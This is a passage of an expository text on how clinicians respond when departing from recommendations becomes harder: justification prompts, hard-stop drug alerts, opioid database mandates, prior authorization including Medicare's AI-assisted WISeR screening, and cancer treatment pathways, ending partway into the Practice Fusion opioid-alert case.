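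Another possible explanation is that the departures from the ventilator protocol were easier to defend. There is hardly any good reason to give an antibiotic to an otherwise healthy adult with a cold, but there are several to give a ventilated patient a larger breath. The patient may not have ARDS, may need more sedation to tolerate small breaths, or may not be clearing enough carbon dioxide. The protocol cites a randomized trial in patients without ARDS that found no difference in deaths or time on the ventilator between smaller and larger breaths. *Lung-protective ventilation strategy in acute respiratory distress syndrome* notes that even in patients with ARDS, clinicians often raise the volume because the standard one does not suit the patient. Clinicians who can briefly write down a respectable reason have little to fear from colleagues who read it. This explanation is also conjecture,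 but it follows from how the prompt should work, and it predicts that written reasons will have the least effect where the recommendation is most open to dispute.

A trial could test whether reputation drives the effect by keeping the box and its wording the same and varying only who will read the answer: nobody, a colleague, or a head of department. If it does, prescribing should change with the audience, even though the effort of typing stays the same.

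The role of knowledge is unclear. The antibiotic researchers assumed that doctors knew the guideline and gave everyone a lesson to make sure. INPUT's researchers thought that lack of knowledge was a major obstacle and expected the prompts to get around it. Asking people why they departed from a target does not help them much if they don't know how to reach it. But INPUT's default did the calculation for them and had no clear effect either, so difficulty with the calculation was probably not the main problem.

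*Clinicians' Perceptions of Behavioral Economic Strategies* (Mehta, Veith and colleagues, 2019) reports earlier interviews with 17 doctors, nurse practitioners and respiratory therapists, who liked designs that filled in the ventilator settings because these saved work. The written-reason design they discussed also filled in the settings. The version in the trial did not, so it added a task for some clinicians without saving anyone effort. This may have made it less popular with clinicians, although no one has compared the two versions.

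The pandemic is the hardest factor to separate out. INPUT started in early 2021, when units were treating many patients with severe COVID-19, and the interviews suggested that this changed how familiar staff were with small breaths and how often they used them. Familiarity could have made the prompts redundant, although the median patient still spent less than half the time on small breaths, which left plenty of room for improvement. This kind of trial depends on comparing earlier and later periods, and changes in patients and staffing over those two years could also have blurred that comparison. The analysis adjusted for COVID-19, but it could do so only partly.

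### What the reasons are worth afterwards

Having to write down a reason discourages clinicians from departing from a recommendation, but it also leaves a record for others. A colleague who sees the patient the next week may want to know why the clinician prescribed an antibiotic, and the committee that maintains the rule, which patients it does not fit.

A specific reason in the antibiotic record, such as suspected pneumonia, helps both readers. The automatic sentence about missing justification accurately records that the doctor entered nothing, but it doesn't show whether the doctor had no reason or just no time to write one. A doctor who cancels the order leaves no reason, so the recorded justifications, like other override data, omit the departures that the prompt prevented.

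A compulsory box has a different weakness, since clinicians can enter text that explains nothing. The ventilator software would not accept an order without a response, but the protocol describes no check on what the response contained, so a full stop or "per team" would presumably have been enough. Blocking empty answers guarantees some text, but it also removes the one clear sign that the clinician had nothing to add. Repeated prompts make copied answers more likely, particularly when three therapists in turn have to explain the same setting for the same patient.

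Reasons chosen from a list are easier to count than free text and can be informative, as when doctors' answers to the kidney-disease alert pointed to its bad timing. But a list gives a hurried doctor something acceptable to click. Persell and colleagues left ready-made reasons out of their prompt, so doctors had to write their own.

The Chicago pilot counted prescriptions and diagnoses but did not grade the reasons doctors wrote. A hospital could do this fairly cheaply by having two clinicians sort a random sample of reasons into empty, copied, generic and specific to the patient, then check the specific ones against the rest of the chart. If nearly all the reasons are generic, requiring them may still deter doctors from departing from the rule, but nobody should use them to judge the doctor or revise the rule.

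### Changing the diagnosis

The antibiotic prompt depends on the diagnosis the doctor enters, so the doctor could avoid it by entering a different diagnosis. A cold could be recorded as a sinus infection, for which an antibiotic is sometimes appropriate. The visit would then no longer count toward the main outcome, and the prescribing rate would appear to improve even though patients took as many antibiotics as before.

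Persell and colleagues looked for relabelled diagnoses in their pilot and found no sign of them. Diagnoses that do not call for antibiotics made up 26.0% of respiratory visits in the year before the trial and 28.7% during it, whereas relabelling colds should have lowered that share. The share of sinus infections and sore throats, which sometimes do call for antibiotics, hardly changed, from 24.9% to 24.3%. Antibiotic prescribing across all respiratory diagnoses fell from 38.7% of visits to 24.2%, which relabelling alone could not have produced. Earlier studies of efforts to reduce antibiotic use had also found no sign of relabelling.

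This is only partly reassuring. Only half of the 28 clinicians had the written-reason prompt, and the comparison pools all 28. The prompt also had no detectable effect on prescribing in that clinic, so the doctors may have felt little pressure to get around it. The larger trial's protocol lists cough, sinus infection and sore throat among the diagnoses that trigger decision support, so relabelling a cold as one of these might have brought up another alert and saved the doctor no effort.

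Therapists could avoid the ventilator prompt by rounding down, because it appeared only when they recorded a tidal volume above the limit. INPUT also measured tidal volumes from what staff had recorded. Since recorded use of small breaths did not clearly rise, there is no indication that rounding down happened on any scale. Where a hospital uses the same entry both to trigger a demand for reasons and to measure success, it would be safer to check the result against data the clinician does not enter, such as the ventilator's own readings or the drugs the pharmacy dispenses.

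## Having to get approval or do extra work

A doctor who only has to write down a reason can still go ahead alone, but stricter rules require the doctor to call a pharmacist, search a database or wait for an insurer's approval. Most of the evidence on these burdens concerns fixed rules and ordinary paperwork. In 2026, however, Medicare, the US health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some people with disabilities, began using AI to screen certain requests for approval.

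### A near-hard stop on two drugs

Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Ordering software normally warns doctors about this, but it gives so many warnings that they stop reading them. Brian Strom's team at the University of Pennsylvania therefore built an alert that followed a fixed rule and was much harder to dismiss. They tested it in a randomized trial at two Philadelphia hospitals, starting in August 2006.

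According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, when a clinician ordered one of the drugs for a patient already on the other, or ordered both together, a pop-up window displayed a message that the order could not go through. The clinician could get past it either by stating in the order that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection, or by leaving the ordering system and telephoning the pharmacist. Penn Medicine calls this a "nearly hard stop", because it blocked the order unless the clinician used a deliberately inconvenient method to certify that the patient needed both drugs.

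The trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the new near-hard-stop alert or to the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist telephoned the prescriber about the combination. The desired response was for the clinician not to reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the near-hard-stop group, compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the usual-practice group.

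The university's ethics board ended the trial after about six months because the new alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately, two with the antibiotic and two with warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. None of the four came to harm, according to Penn Medicine. The same board had at first rejected the study because it thought the alert would so obviously work that withholding it from half the clinicians would be unethical.

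Clinicians dropped 111 of the 194 orders, about 85 more than the roughly 26 expected at the usual-practice rate, so the alert caused roughly one known delay for every 21 extra orders it stopped. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how many of the other patients would have bled, which the published results do not show. The ten-minute measure is also crude, because it counts as a success both a clinician who gave up a dangerous combination and one who spent half an hour trying to reach the pharmacist about a patient who needed both drugs. About 300 patients a year at the two hospitals still received the combination under the usual practice, sometimes for a good reason such as HIV.

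The designers built in an exemption for the one good reason they had foreseen for ordering both drugs, but anyone with a different good reason had to make the telephone call.

Delays like these seem to be uncommon in research on prescribing alerts, though most alerts are easier to override. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, found that almost all the studies reported better prescribing, and most of those that followed patients also reported better outcomes. The review highlights the Philadelphia trial and an alert intended to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment around heart surgery. Surgical infections rose after the second alert was introduced. Both alerts changed prescribing as intended, so a hospital that monitored only prescriptions would have considered both successful.

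A hard stop's effect on treatment depends on what the clinician must do to clear it. The San Francisco hospitals' hard stop for NSAIDs accepted any answer and had no effect on orders. The one in Philadelphia accepted only one answer, and every other case needed a second person. Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan uses something in between, a password that doctors enter to override a drug interaction alert (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015, *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*).

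### Separating hassle from information

The Philadelphia alert warned clinicians of a danger and also made the order harder to place, so the trial cannot show which of the two changed their minds. Economists have separated these effects for a different requirement, the database check before an opioid prescription that one of the Michigan trainees mentioned.

Prescription drug monitoring programs are databases of the controlled drugs that pharmacies have dispensed to each patient. They help doctors spot people who collect opioids from several prescribers. Kentucky had run one since 1999, but only about a third of its eligible prescribers had registered by June 2012. In July, the state required doctors to register and to search the database before prescribing most opioids. Registration rose to about 95% within a few months, and monthly searches increased from under 100,000 to over 350,000.

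*Hassle Costs versus Information* (Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson, 2022) examined the mandate's effect in emergency departments, using insurance claims from Kentucky and 34 states without such a mandate. Emergency departments suit the question because patients cannot choose a doctor known to prescribe opioids readily. The doctors also know little about their patients' histories and are short of time, so both the information and the effort of getting it could affect what they prescribe. The share of patients who received an opioid after a visit fell by about 20% in Kentucky.

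In their model, a doctor prescribes when the benefit to the patient is greater than the effort of writing the prescription. Suppose an opioid is worth 8 units to a patient with a broken arm and 2 to one with back pain, and writing the prescription takes 1 unit of effort. Both patients get it. If logging in and searching raises the effort to 3, the patient with back pain no longer gets the opioid, although the doctor has learned nothing new about either patient. This is called the hassle effect. The information effect comes from what the doctor finds in the search. If it reveals that the patient with the broken arm has been collecting opioids elsewhere, the expected benefit falls from 8 to 2 and the doctor decides against prescribing.

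To measure the effects of hassle and information separately, Alpert and colleagues divided patients by whether they had filled an opioid prescription in the previous six months. For patients who had not, the database shows nothing that should discourage a doctor from prescribing, so they attribute any fall in prescribing to hassle. For patients who had, they attribute the fall to both hassle and information. If prescribing for a certain diagnosis fell by 6 percentage points in the first group and 10 in the second, hassle would account for 6 of the 10 points and information for 4. Using this method, they attribute 69% of the overall fall to hassle and 31% to information.

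A clean record might also reassure a doctor who would otherwise have refused, which would raise prescribing in the first group and hide some of the hassle effect. Alpert and colleagues argue that this should rarely happen, because a doctor who doesn't intend to prescribe has no reason to search. The method also assumes that hassle deters doctors equally in both groups when patients have the same diagnosis. That is harder to verify, since a doctor may notice signs of past opioid use that insurance claims don't record.

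The 69% also includes more than the time it takes to log in. A doctor who has to search a state database may become more aware that the state is watching, and so may prescribe less to every kind of patient. Alpert and colleagues expect this effect to be small because the database existed before the mandate. But their comparison cannot separate this effect from that of the effort of searching, so the figure is better read as the share due to everything about the requirement except the patient's record.

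Earlier programs support the idea that effort matters. Some states used to make doctors fill in a triplicate paper form to prescribe the most tightly controlled drugs, which greatly reduced opioid use. The first electronic databases collected similar information from pharmacies with little work for doctors, and they had minimal effects. Prescribing fell again once states required doctors to search the databases. But Kentucky's drop was unusually large, and Ukert and Polsky (2023) compared several states and found that only the broadest mandates reduced prescribing after emergency visits.

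Among patients with no recent opioids, the hassle of the search sharply reduced prescribing for low back pain, headaches and sprains, which generally do not call for an opioid, but did not change prescribing for fractures and kidney stones, which generally do. The search therefore met the earlier condition for when making departures harder helps, because it deterred bad prescriptions far more readily than good ones. Patients without recent opioids were also less likely to return to an emergency department over the following year.

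This is the best evidence so far that a burden can by itself improve care. It still has a large gap, because insurance claims don't record pain. A patient with unusually severe back pain counts as an inappropriate case in these data, and if that patient went home and suffered, the results would not show it.

The finding creates a difficult choice for hospitals that want to let doctors search the database with one click from the patient's record. If most of the benefit came from the trouble of searching, making searches easier could bring back some of the poor prescriptions. Alpert and colleagues recommend monitoring such changes for this reason, though they also cite a study that found fewer opioid-related deaths in states with policies to integrate the two systems. Easier searches may lead doctors to use the information more often, which would reduce poor prescriptions.

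### What prior authorization deters, saves and costs

Prior authorization also requires extra work from doctors, but unlike in Kentucky, the insurer can refuse the request. The doctor fills out a form explaining why the patient needs the restricted drug and what else the patient has tried, usually attaches medical records, and waits one to five business days. In a 2009 survey, practices spent an average of 20.4 hours a week per doctor on this work, including staff time.

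Measuring the effect is difficult because sicker patients may choose plans with fewer restrictions. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by studying low-income members of Medicare's drug insurance. Medicare randomly assigns a plan to those who do not choose one, and 91% of those in the study stayed with it. They also pay almost nothing for covered drugs, so price hardly affects what they take. The researchers could therefore compare similar people in the same region and year, some in plans that required authorization for a certain drug and some in plans that covered it without authorization.

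Requiring authorization reduced the number of people using a drug by 26.9%. About half of the people deterred took a related drug instead, and the rest took nothing from that class. People who switch to an equally good drug may lose little, but those who go without lose more, unless the prescription was unnecessary.

Brot and colleagues then simulated a ban on prior authorization, using the restrictions that applied from 2007 to 2015. The figures below are per member per year.

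| Effect of having prior authorization | Amount |
|---|---|
| Drug spending avoided | $96 |
| Cost of the paperwork to doctors and insurers | $10 |
| Value to patients of the drugs they go without, if it deters only the least valuable uses | $56 |
| The same, if it deters patients at random | $207 |

The savings are nearly ten times the paperwork costs, which contradicts the common view that prior authorization is mere waste. The $10 is an estimate based on earlier studies of what each request costs, but the true figure would have to be far higher to reverse the result. It is much less clear whether patients are better off. After paperwork costs, the saving is $86, which is more than $56 but less than half of $207. On this comparison, authorization is worthwhile only if it is well targeted at low-value prescriptions. It had a smaller effect on classes of drugs with high benefits, which suggests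 that it is targeted to some extent. The estimates of its effects on health were too imprecise to rule out either serious harm or a substantial improvement.

The two values for patients come from how people respond to prices, because nobody can observe what a drug was worth to someone who didn't get it. People with little money may be unwilling to pay for a drug that would do them a lot of good, so even $207 could be too low.

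The result also depends on which drugs insurers restrict. Suppose each request costs $20 in staff time and the requirement deters 27 of every 100 users. For a drug that costs $5,000 a year, 100 requests cost $2,000 and save $135,000, ignoring the cost of substitutes. For a drug that costs $50 a year, the same requests save only $1,350. Brot and colleagues similarly found in a simulation that extending authorization to every unrestricted drug would cost more in paperwork than it would save.

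Brot and colleagues suspect that burdens work best when they make the doctor supply useful information, and they cite a study of physical therapy in which the benefit came mostly from the insurer's checking and little from the effort. This is somewhat at odds with Kentucky, where doctors gave no one a justification and the effort alone seems to have improved the choice of patients. One possible explanation for the difference is that emergency doctors already knew that opioids do little for a sprain, so even a small burden was enough to sway them. For an expensive specialist drug, the doctor and the insurer may disagree about who benefits, and effort alone would not settle that.

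### What carries over to software's advice

Neither requirement is algorithmic advice. Kentucky's law did not recommend for or against an opioid in a particular patient, and an insurer's restriction reflects a drug's price as well as its medical merits. These studies therefore provide no evidence about how much doctors trust a prediction. They do show how doctors respond when one option becomes more work but their medical view stays the same. Studies of defaults and alerts usually cannot separate this effect from the other burdens of departing from a recommendation.

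Both requirements add a burden to every departure, which in the threshold model can stop even a doctor who is certain of their judgment. Doctors in Kentucky continued to prescribe for fractures, so the search must have been a small burden compared with the benefit they saw for those patients. An approval that takes weeks could have a very different effect.

Another difference is where the burden falls. Kentucky put it on prescribing opioids to any patient, and doctors were already prescribing them too often. A hospital that makes doctors justify departures from an algorithm puts the burden on whichever option the algorithm rejects for that patient. If the algorithm wrongly recommends against an opioid for a fracture, the doctor has to do extra work to give the right treatment. If it wrongly recommends an opioid for a sprain, the doctor has to do extra work to avoid prescribing one, which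 was never true in Kentucky. Kentucky's favourable result depended on the burden usually discouraging the worse option, and the hospital's rule would do the same only if the algorithm were accurate.

### WISeR: technology companies that screen requests

Original Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, used to require prior authorization for very few services. Prior authorization is far more common in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative, where denials and appeals have caused long disputes. In January 2026, CMS expanded prior authorization in Original Medicare through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and is due to run through 2031.

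The program covers 13 kinds of service, including spinal steroid injections for back pain, implants that stimulate nerves, and skin substitutes for wounds. Emergency care is exempt. According to CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025), doctors can either ask for approval before treating a patient or treat first and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays it. A doctor who treats first avoids waiting for approval but risks not getting paid.

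Six technology companies, one per state, use AI to help check the requests against Medicare's existing coverage rules. The software helps to judge the treating doctor's request rather than advising the doctor. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* reports that CMS requires a licensed clinician to make any recommendation not to pay. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* doubt that this protects patients, because busy reviewers are prone to automation bias too.

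CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the program, puts this share at up to 25% and reports that CMS's actuary warned of an incentive to deny as many claims as possible. Companies earn nothing from a denial reversed on appeal. CMS also scores them on speed and accuracy, but a poor score lowers their payment by only 5% to 10%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS to obtain the program's records.

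At the top rate, a company would earn $2,500 for refusing a $10,000 implant and nothing for approving it. A poor quality score would cut the $2,500 to between $2,250 and $2,375, so the penalty for bad decisions is small compared with the reward for refusing. Neither the company nor the doctor is paid according to whether the patient gets better. Original Medicare pays doctors for each service they perform, which gives them the opposite incentive and is partly why CMS created WISeR.

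According to records EFF obtained, one request waited 83 days for an answer, although CMS expected answers within 72 hours. The records also show that two of the companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix, the company for Washington, refused more than it approved. Georgetown University's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report that 62% of Texas requests were approved at first, and 84% after a physician reviewed those that initially failed. If so, physicians approved nearly three-fifths of the requests that had failed the first check, which means that check delayed a lot of care that met Medicare's rules.

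The first study of the program's effect appeared in *JAMA* in October 2026. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country, before the launch and in the six months after it. Spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, and the remaining services fell by 19.5%. Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First* reports no real drop in services that CMS had planned to include but left out. This makes it hard to attribute the declines to an unrelated change in the six states.

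Injections were down about 21% in the first three months and 9% in the next three, while the drop in the other services barely changed. Doctors may have learned how to get injections approved, or patients who had been waiting may have been treated. If delayed injections account for much of the early drop, the lasting effect will be smaller than 15%.

Neprash said that the study cannot show whether the missing care was "wasteful or necessary". It also cannot show how much of the fall came from refusals and how much from doctors not requesting approval. Data from Ohio could help separate the two. Innovaccer, the company handling requests there, told CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. If treatment fell as much in Ohio during that period as elsewhere, the cause there could not be refusals and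 would have to be the trouble of applying, the wait or the expectation of refusal.

The number of treatments is also a poor measure of spending. KFF, a health-policy research group whose figures Financial Express quotes, calculated that the services in WISeR cost Original Medicare $12.3 billion in 2024, including $10.3 billion for skin substitutes. Spending on skin substitutes had grown so fast that government inspectors warned of fraud. A program could save a great deal by stopping improper claims for skin substitutes but little by stopping those for back injections, even though back injections account for most of the patients.

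Some of those patients have taken on part of the burden themselves. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher who drove two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every three months for a spinal injection. When he arrived for one appointment in 2026, he learned that he now needed approval and had to come back, so a single injection took ten hours of driving. His clinic then asked him to make another trip to fill in a form about how he felt, and he didn't go. In Kentucky, the doctor did the extra work and could weigh it against the patient's need. When patients do the work, care may go to those who can manage the journey, who are not necessarily those who need it most. Brot and colleagues note that research on burdens placed on benefit recipients has tended to find that these burdens screen out high-value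 uses.

CMS points to better results from an earlier program that required prior authorization for regular, non-emergency ambulance rides. An evaluation found no rise in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. This is evidence that approval rules can cut spending safely, but those measures would miss most of the harm doctors now describe, which is pain, because a patient can wait a month in considerable pain for an injection without going to hospital.

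Senate Democrats tried to end the program in the summer of 2026 but lost on a party-line vote. Planning documents released to EFF list urgent services that CMS might add later, including air ambulances and cancer treatment, although the official in charge said in June that no changes to the list of covered services were under consideration. A three-day delay prolongs the pain of a patient waiting for a back injection, but it could do irreversible damage with some urgent treatments. Delays of that length were enough to end the warfarin trial.

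CMS also plans a "gold card", which would exempt doctors with a good record of compliance from the requirement. This would spare doctors whose requests are nearly always sound, so the program would deter fewer good treatments for each bad one it stopped. The benefit would depend on how CMS defines a good record. If CMS uses the share of requests approved, a doctor could protect the exemption by never requesting anything doubtful, including treatments that a few unusual patients need.

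## Cancer treatment pathways and who decides what they recommend

An oncology pathway shows a doctor one preferred treatment for each type of patient while the doctor is still choosing, whereas prior authorization applies after the choice. *What Do We Mean When We Talk About Clinical Pathways*, an introduction from the trade publisher HMP Global Learning Network, explains that guidelines cover what an oncologist could do and pathways cover what an oncologist should do, but neither covers what an oncologist must do. Hospitals run some pathways and insurers run others. Committees write them as fixed rules, without machine learning.

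The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), the professional society for cancer doctors, estimated in *Criteria for High-Quality Clinical Pathways in Oncology* (2016) that 60 US health plans were using cancer treatment pathways by 2016. ASCO also reported that the number of practices saying they complied with a pathway program rose by 42% between 2014 and 2016.

### Two patients with the same cancer

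Rice, Hamilton and Jackman describe a web-based tool that doctors at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston use whenever they make a new treatment decision. The oncologist enters the features of the cancer, and the tool shows a preferred regimen, meaning a set of drugs with doses and a schedule. Suppose it shows the same regimen for two untreated patients with lung cancer of the same type and stage. One patient is otherwise healthy, so the oncologist orders the regimen. The other already has numb hands from diabetes, and the regimen includes a drug that can damage nerves, so the oncologist chooses different drugs and records why.

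David Jackman, who directs the Dana-Farber pathways, told The Hospitalist that using the tool takes a minute or two and that doctors typically need it less than once per half-day clinic. He wants doctors to leave the pathway when they think that is right, as long as they give the reason.

UPMC, a Pittsburgh hospital system, had a stricter rule when researchers studied its pathways. When a doctor chose an off-pathway treatment, other doctors reviewed the choice and usually ruled within two days. The table gives a simplified count of the steps.

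| Step | Patient who fits | Patient with numb hands, Dana-Farber | Patient with numb hands, UPMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the cancer's features | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Choose a regimen | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Record a reason | | 3 | 3 |
| Wait for peer review | | | 4 |
| Order the drugs | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The patient's insurer may add steps, and its preferred regimen may differ from the hospital's. *Care Pathways in US Healthcare Settings* (2016) reports that pathway programs commonly allow off-pathway choices but attach administrative or financial consequences to them.

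The count also depends on how detailed the pathway is. If the committee had written a separate branch for patients with nerve damage, the patient with numb hands would have received the same drugs but counted as on pathway too, and the doctor would not have had to record a reason for deviating. Two hospitals can therefore give identical patients the same treatment and still report different adherence rates.

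UPMC reports on 6,965 treatment decisions, probably for radiotherapy, that doctors at 22 sites entered in 2015. The doctors followed the pathway in 91.3% of these decisions. Peer reviewers examined the other 605 and approved more than 99% of them, so they refused six at most.

The approval rate may mean that doctors almost always had good reasons and that about 600 patients waited for a review they did not need. It may also mean that the prospect of review had already discouraged doctors from making weaker requests. Roswell Park, a cancer center in Buffalo, New York, also examines the reasons for off-pathway treatment, but HMP Global Learning Network's *Beyond Adherence* reports that its reviews neither delay care nor add to doctors' work. The hospital still learns why its doctors depart from the pathway, but it cannot use these reviews to stop a bad choice before treatment starts.

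### How a committee picks the preferred treatment

ClinicalPath, formerly Via, is a commercial pathway product that the publisher Elsevier sells to cancer centers. A committee for each disease compares treatments by efficacy, then toxicity, then cost, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Elsevier's ClinicalPath*, an interview with the vendor. Elsevier's current product page, *Access evidence-based oncology decision support and analytics with ClinicalPath*, lists the same three criteria.

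Suppose patients live for a median of 14 months on regimen A, 14 on B and 11 on C. The committee rejects C, however cheap it is. If A causes serious side effects in 40% of patients and B in 25%, the committee prefers B even at twice the price. Cost matters only if A and B also have similar side effects. AJMC's *Considerations for Developing a Clinical Pathway* quotes Kathy Lokay of Via as saying that cost mattered about 5% of the time across the main branches of Via's drug pathways. The share of patients could be higher or lower, since some branches cover far more people than others.

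The recommendation depends heavily on which results the committee treats as a tie. If it considers 13 and 14 months equivalent, it can recommend the treatment that gives patients a month less because that treatment has milder side effects or costs less. That may be a sensible choice, but some patients would choose differently, and they can't object if they don't know about the trade-off.

Dana-Farber began with Via's platform, where it could change only the treatments at the ends of the decision tree's branches. After about a year, it also wanted to control the branching, which determines which facts about a patient affect the recommendation. It built its own drug-treatment pathways and introduced them in 2017, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Dana-Farber Pathways*.

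OncLive's *Dana-Farber Embraces Pathways in Clinical Practice* describes committees of doctors, nurses and pharmacists who specialize in each disease and meet several times a year to discuss new drugs and studies. A separate pathways team provides cost information and shows each committee how often doctors left the pathway at each branch, what they used instead and why. If many doctors reject the same recommendation for the same reason, the committee has grounds to reconsider it.

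Other pathways have been less open. Zon, Frame and colleagues (2016) complained in *American Society of Clinical Oncology Policy Statement on Clinical Pathways in Oncology* that many developers did not reveal how they weighed benefits, side effects and costs. ASCO's 15 criteria include whether practising specialists play a central part, whether the developer publishes its methods and evidence, and whether all contributors to the content disclose conflicts of interest. They also include a full review at least once a year and faster updates when important results appear.

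ASCO later reviewed the main commercial programs and found that they largely met these criteria. A 2026 version of Elsevier's *ClinicalPath Named an ASCO Recognized Quality Solution* advertises recognition under ASCO's certification program. This offers some reassurance about how the committees work, but it does not show that any particular recommendation is right.

### Why the target is below 100%

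Hospitals and insurers measure adherence as the share of decisions that follow the pathway. An early Dana-Farber report published by the American Hospital Association gave 75% adherence across 3,769 decisions, within an expected range of 70% to 80%. HMP Global Learning Network's account of Roswell Park gives 80% to 85% as the usual target. ASCO calls 100% adherence "unreasonable, undesirable, and potentially unsafe" in its policy statement, because some patients have other illnesses or different goals for treatment.

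Stephen Edge, who leads the Roswell Park program, considers all such figures arbitrary and says that no data connect any particular rate with better care. A simple example supports his view. Suppose two doctors each have 100 patients and a target of 80% adherence. One works at a referral center, where 30 patients have good reasons for a different treatment, and can reach the target only by giving ten of them the wrong treatment. The other has ten such patients and could depart from the pathway without good reason for ten more and still reach the target.

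Chance also affects individual doctors' rates. If one patient in five needs an off-pathway treatment, a doctor who always chooses correctly but makes only 20 decisions will have an on-pathway rate below 70% about 9% of the time. ASCO's criteria include whether targets reflect the strength of the evidence for each disease, and whether public reports give only combined rates rather than those of single doctors or practices. A misleading rate does little harm if colleagues only discuss it, but it can do much more if someone's income depends on it.

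### Paying doctors to stay on the pathway

In July 2014 the insurer WellPoint, later renamed Anthem, began paying oncologists $350 a month for each patient on one of its preferred regimens. The program started with breast, lung and colorectal cancer, according to AJMC's *Insurers Use Incentives to Guide Cancer Treatment Plans*. Oncologists paid no penalty for choosing another regimen, but over six months of treatment that choice cost them $2,100 per patient in forgone payments. Other insurers have offered a share of any savings or approved coverage in advance.

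In July 2021, Anthem reduced the payment for some hormonal and oral drugs from every month to once at the start of treatment (Anthem, 2021). It stopped the payments at the end of 2022 but kept the pathways (Anthem, *Enhanced reimbursement for voluntary Cancer Care Quality Program to be discontinued*, 2022). The company that ran the pathways is now called Carelon. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan still offers possible extra payment for following Carelon's pathways, but only for members of one retirees' health trust.

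Even with the payments, practices still had to find out which treatment each insurer preferred. Soon after WellPoint's announcement, Ted Okon of the Community Oncology Alliance said in AJMC's *WellPoint Initiative May Challenge Some Practices* that he knew of a practice with five pathways to track. Zon and colleagues report that some practices had to follow eight or more pathways for the same type and stage of cancer. Doctors had already entered the patient's details in the medical record, but they usually had to request approval outside it.

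ASCO's criteria document warns that virtually identical patients may receive different drugs because their insurers differ. Pathways are meant to reduce differences in treatment between doctors, but in a practice where this happens, they replace some of those with differences between insurance plans. The document also warns that seeking approval for off-pathway treatment can cause harmful delays.

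Zon and colleagues asked insurers to let each practice use a single pathway for all patients with the same diagnosis, and to drop prior authorization automatically for both on-pathway care and justified departures. Including the departures matters because dropping prior authorization only for on-pathway care would reduce doctors' work overall but increase the difference in effort between the recommended treatment and any other.

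Robin Zon later said in eHealth Initiative's *Cancer Care with Clinical Pathways* (2023) that doctors keep their autonomy because they can go off pathway when they disagree. This argument is convincing at Dana-Farber, where doctors who go off pathway have to give a reason, but less convincing where they have to argue with an insurer while the patient waits.

### Cost and survival

Zon and colleagues cite a study of lung cancer patients in which certain outpatient costs were 35% lower for those treated according to a pathway, with equivalent health outcomes. They cite another in which pathway treatment for colon cancer saved more than 30%.

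Neither figure shows how much a hospital would save by adopting a pathway. Doctors leave a pathway partly because a patient is unusual, and unusual patients may cost more whatever drugs they get. Equal survival could also hide a disadvantage of the pathway, because if the off-pathway patients were sicker to begin with, we would expect the on-pathway patients to do better.

Comparing everyone treated before and after a pathway begins avoids that problem, because it includes patients whose doctors departed from the pathway. Dana-Farber used this design to study the first year of care for advanced lung cancer, comparing 160 patients from 2012 with 210 from 2014. But new drugs, prices and genetic tests can also change costs and survival within two years. Randomly assigning clinics to start at different times, as the palliative care trial did, would help separate the pathway's effects from the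 effects of these other changes.

Cigna and its contractor eviCore reported that on-pathway prescribing rose by 5.2% and that their program saved $24 million over 18 months, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The program included calls between the oncologist and a reviewing doctor, some of which changed the treatment ordered. These are the companies' own figures, and an insurer's savings do not show that patients fared equally well. *Cancer Care Pathways*, a review of commercial products, found very little published evidence on the pathways that academic hospitals built for themselves. The case for pathways is therefore stronger on drug spending than on survival.

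### Practice Fusion sells a prompt

The committees at Dana-Farber and ClinicalPath set out to find the best treatment, but Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, let a drug maker help write clinical advice to increase sales of the drug maker's products. Practice Fusion provided its electronic health record to tens of thousands of clinicians, generally for free, and earned money partly by charging drug companies for alerts. It admitted the arrangement in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), where the drug maker appears as "Pharma Co. X". Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, later admitted making the payments, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Pleads Guilty to Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*.

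The alert concerned extended-release opioids, which are for severe, continuous pain that other treatments cannot control. Doctors had become more cautious with opioids, and Purdue was worried about falling doses. Practice Fusion calculated that an alert about pain would earn Purdue 5.8 to 7.8 times what it cost. An employee told colleagues to leave this calculation out of the written proposal and explain it in person. Purdue agreed to pay $959,700, and its marketing staff helped design the alert. They asked Practice Fusion to list extended-release opioids among the treatment options. The company's chief medical officer, who had no experience prescribing these drugs, approved the change.

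In March 2016, while the companies were designing the alert, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain. It recommended other treatments over opioids and advised doctors who did use opioids to start with the immediate-release kind. People at both companies read the guideline but did not build its recommendations into the alert.

The alert went live that July, in three parts.

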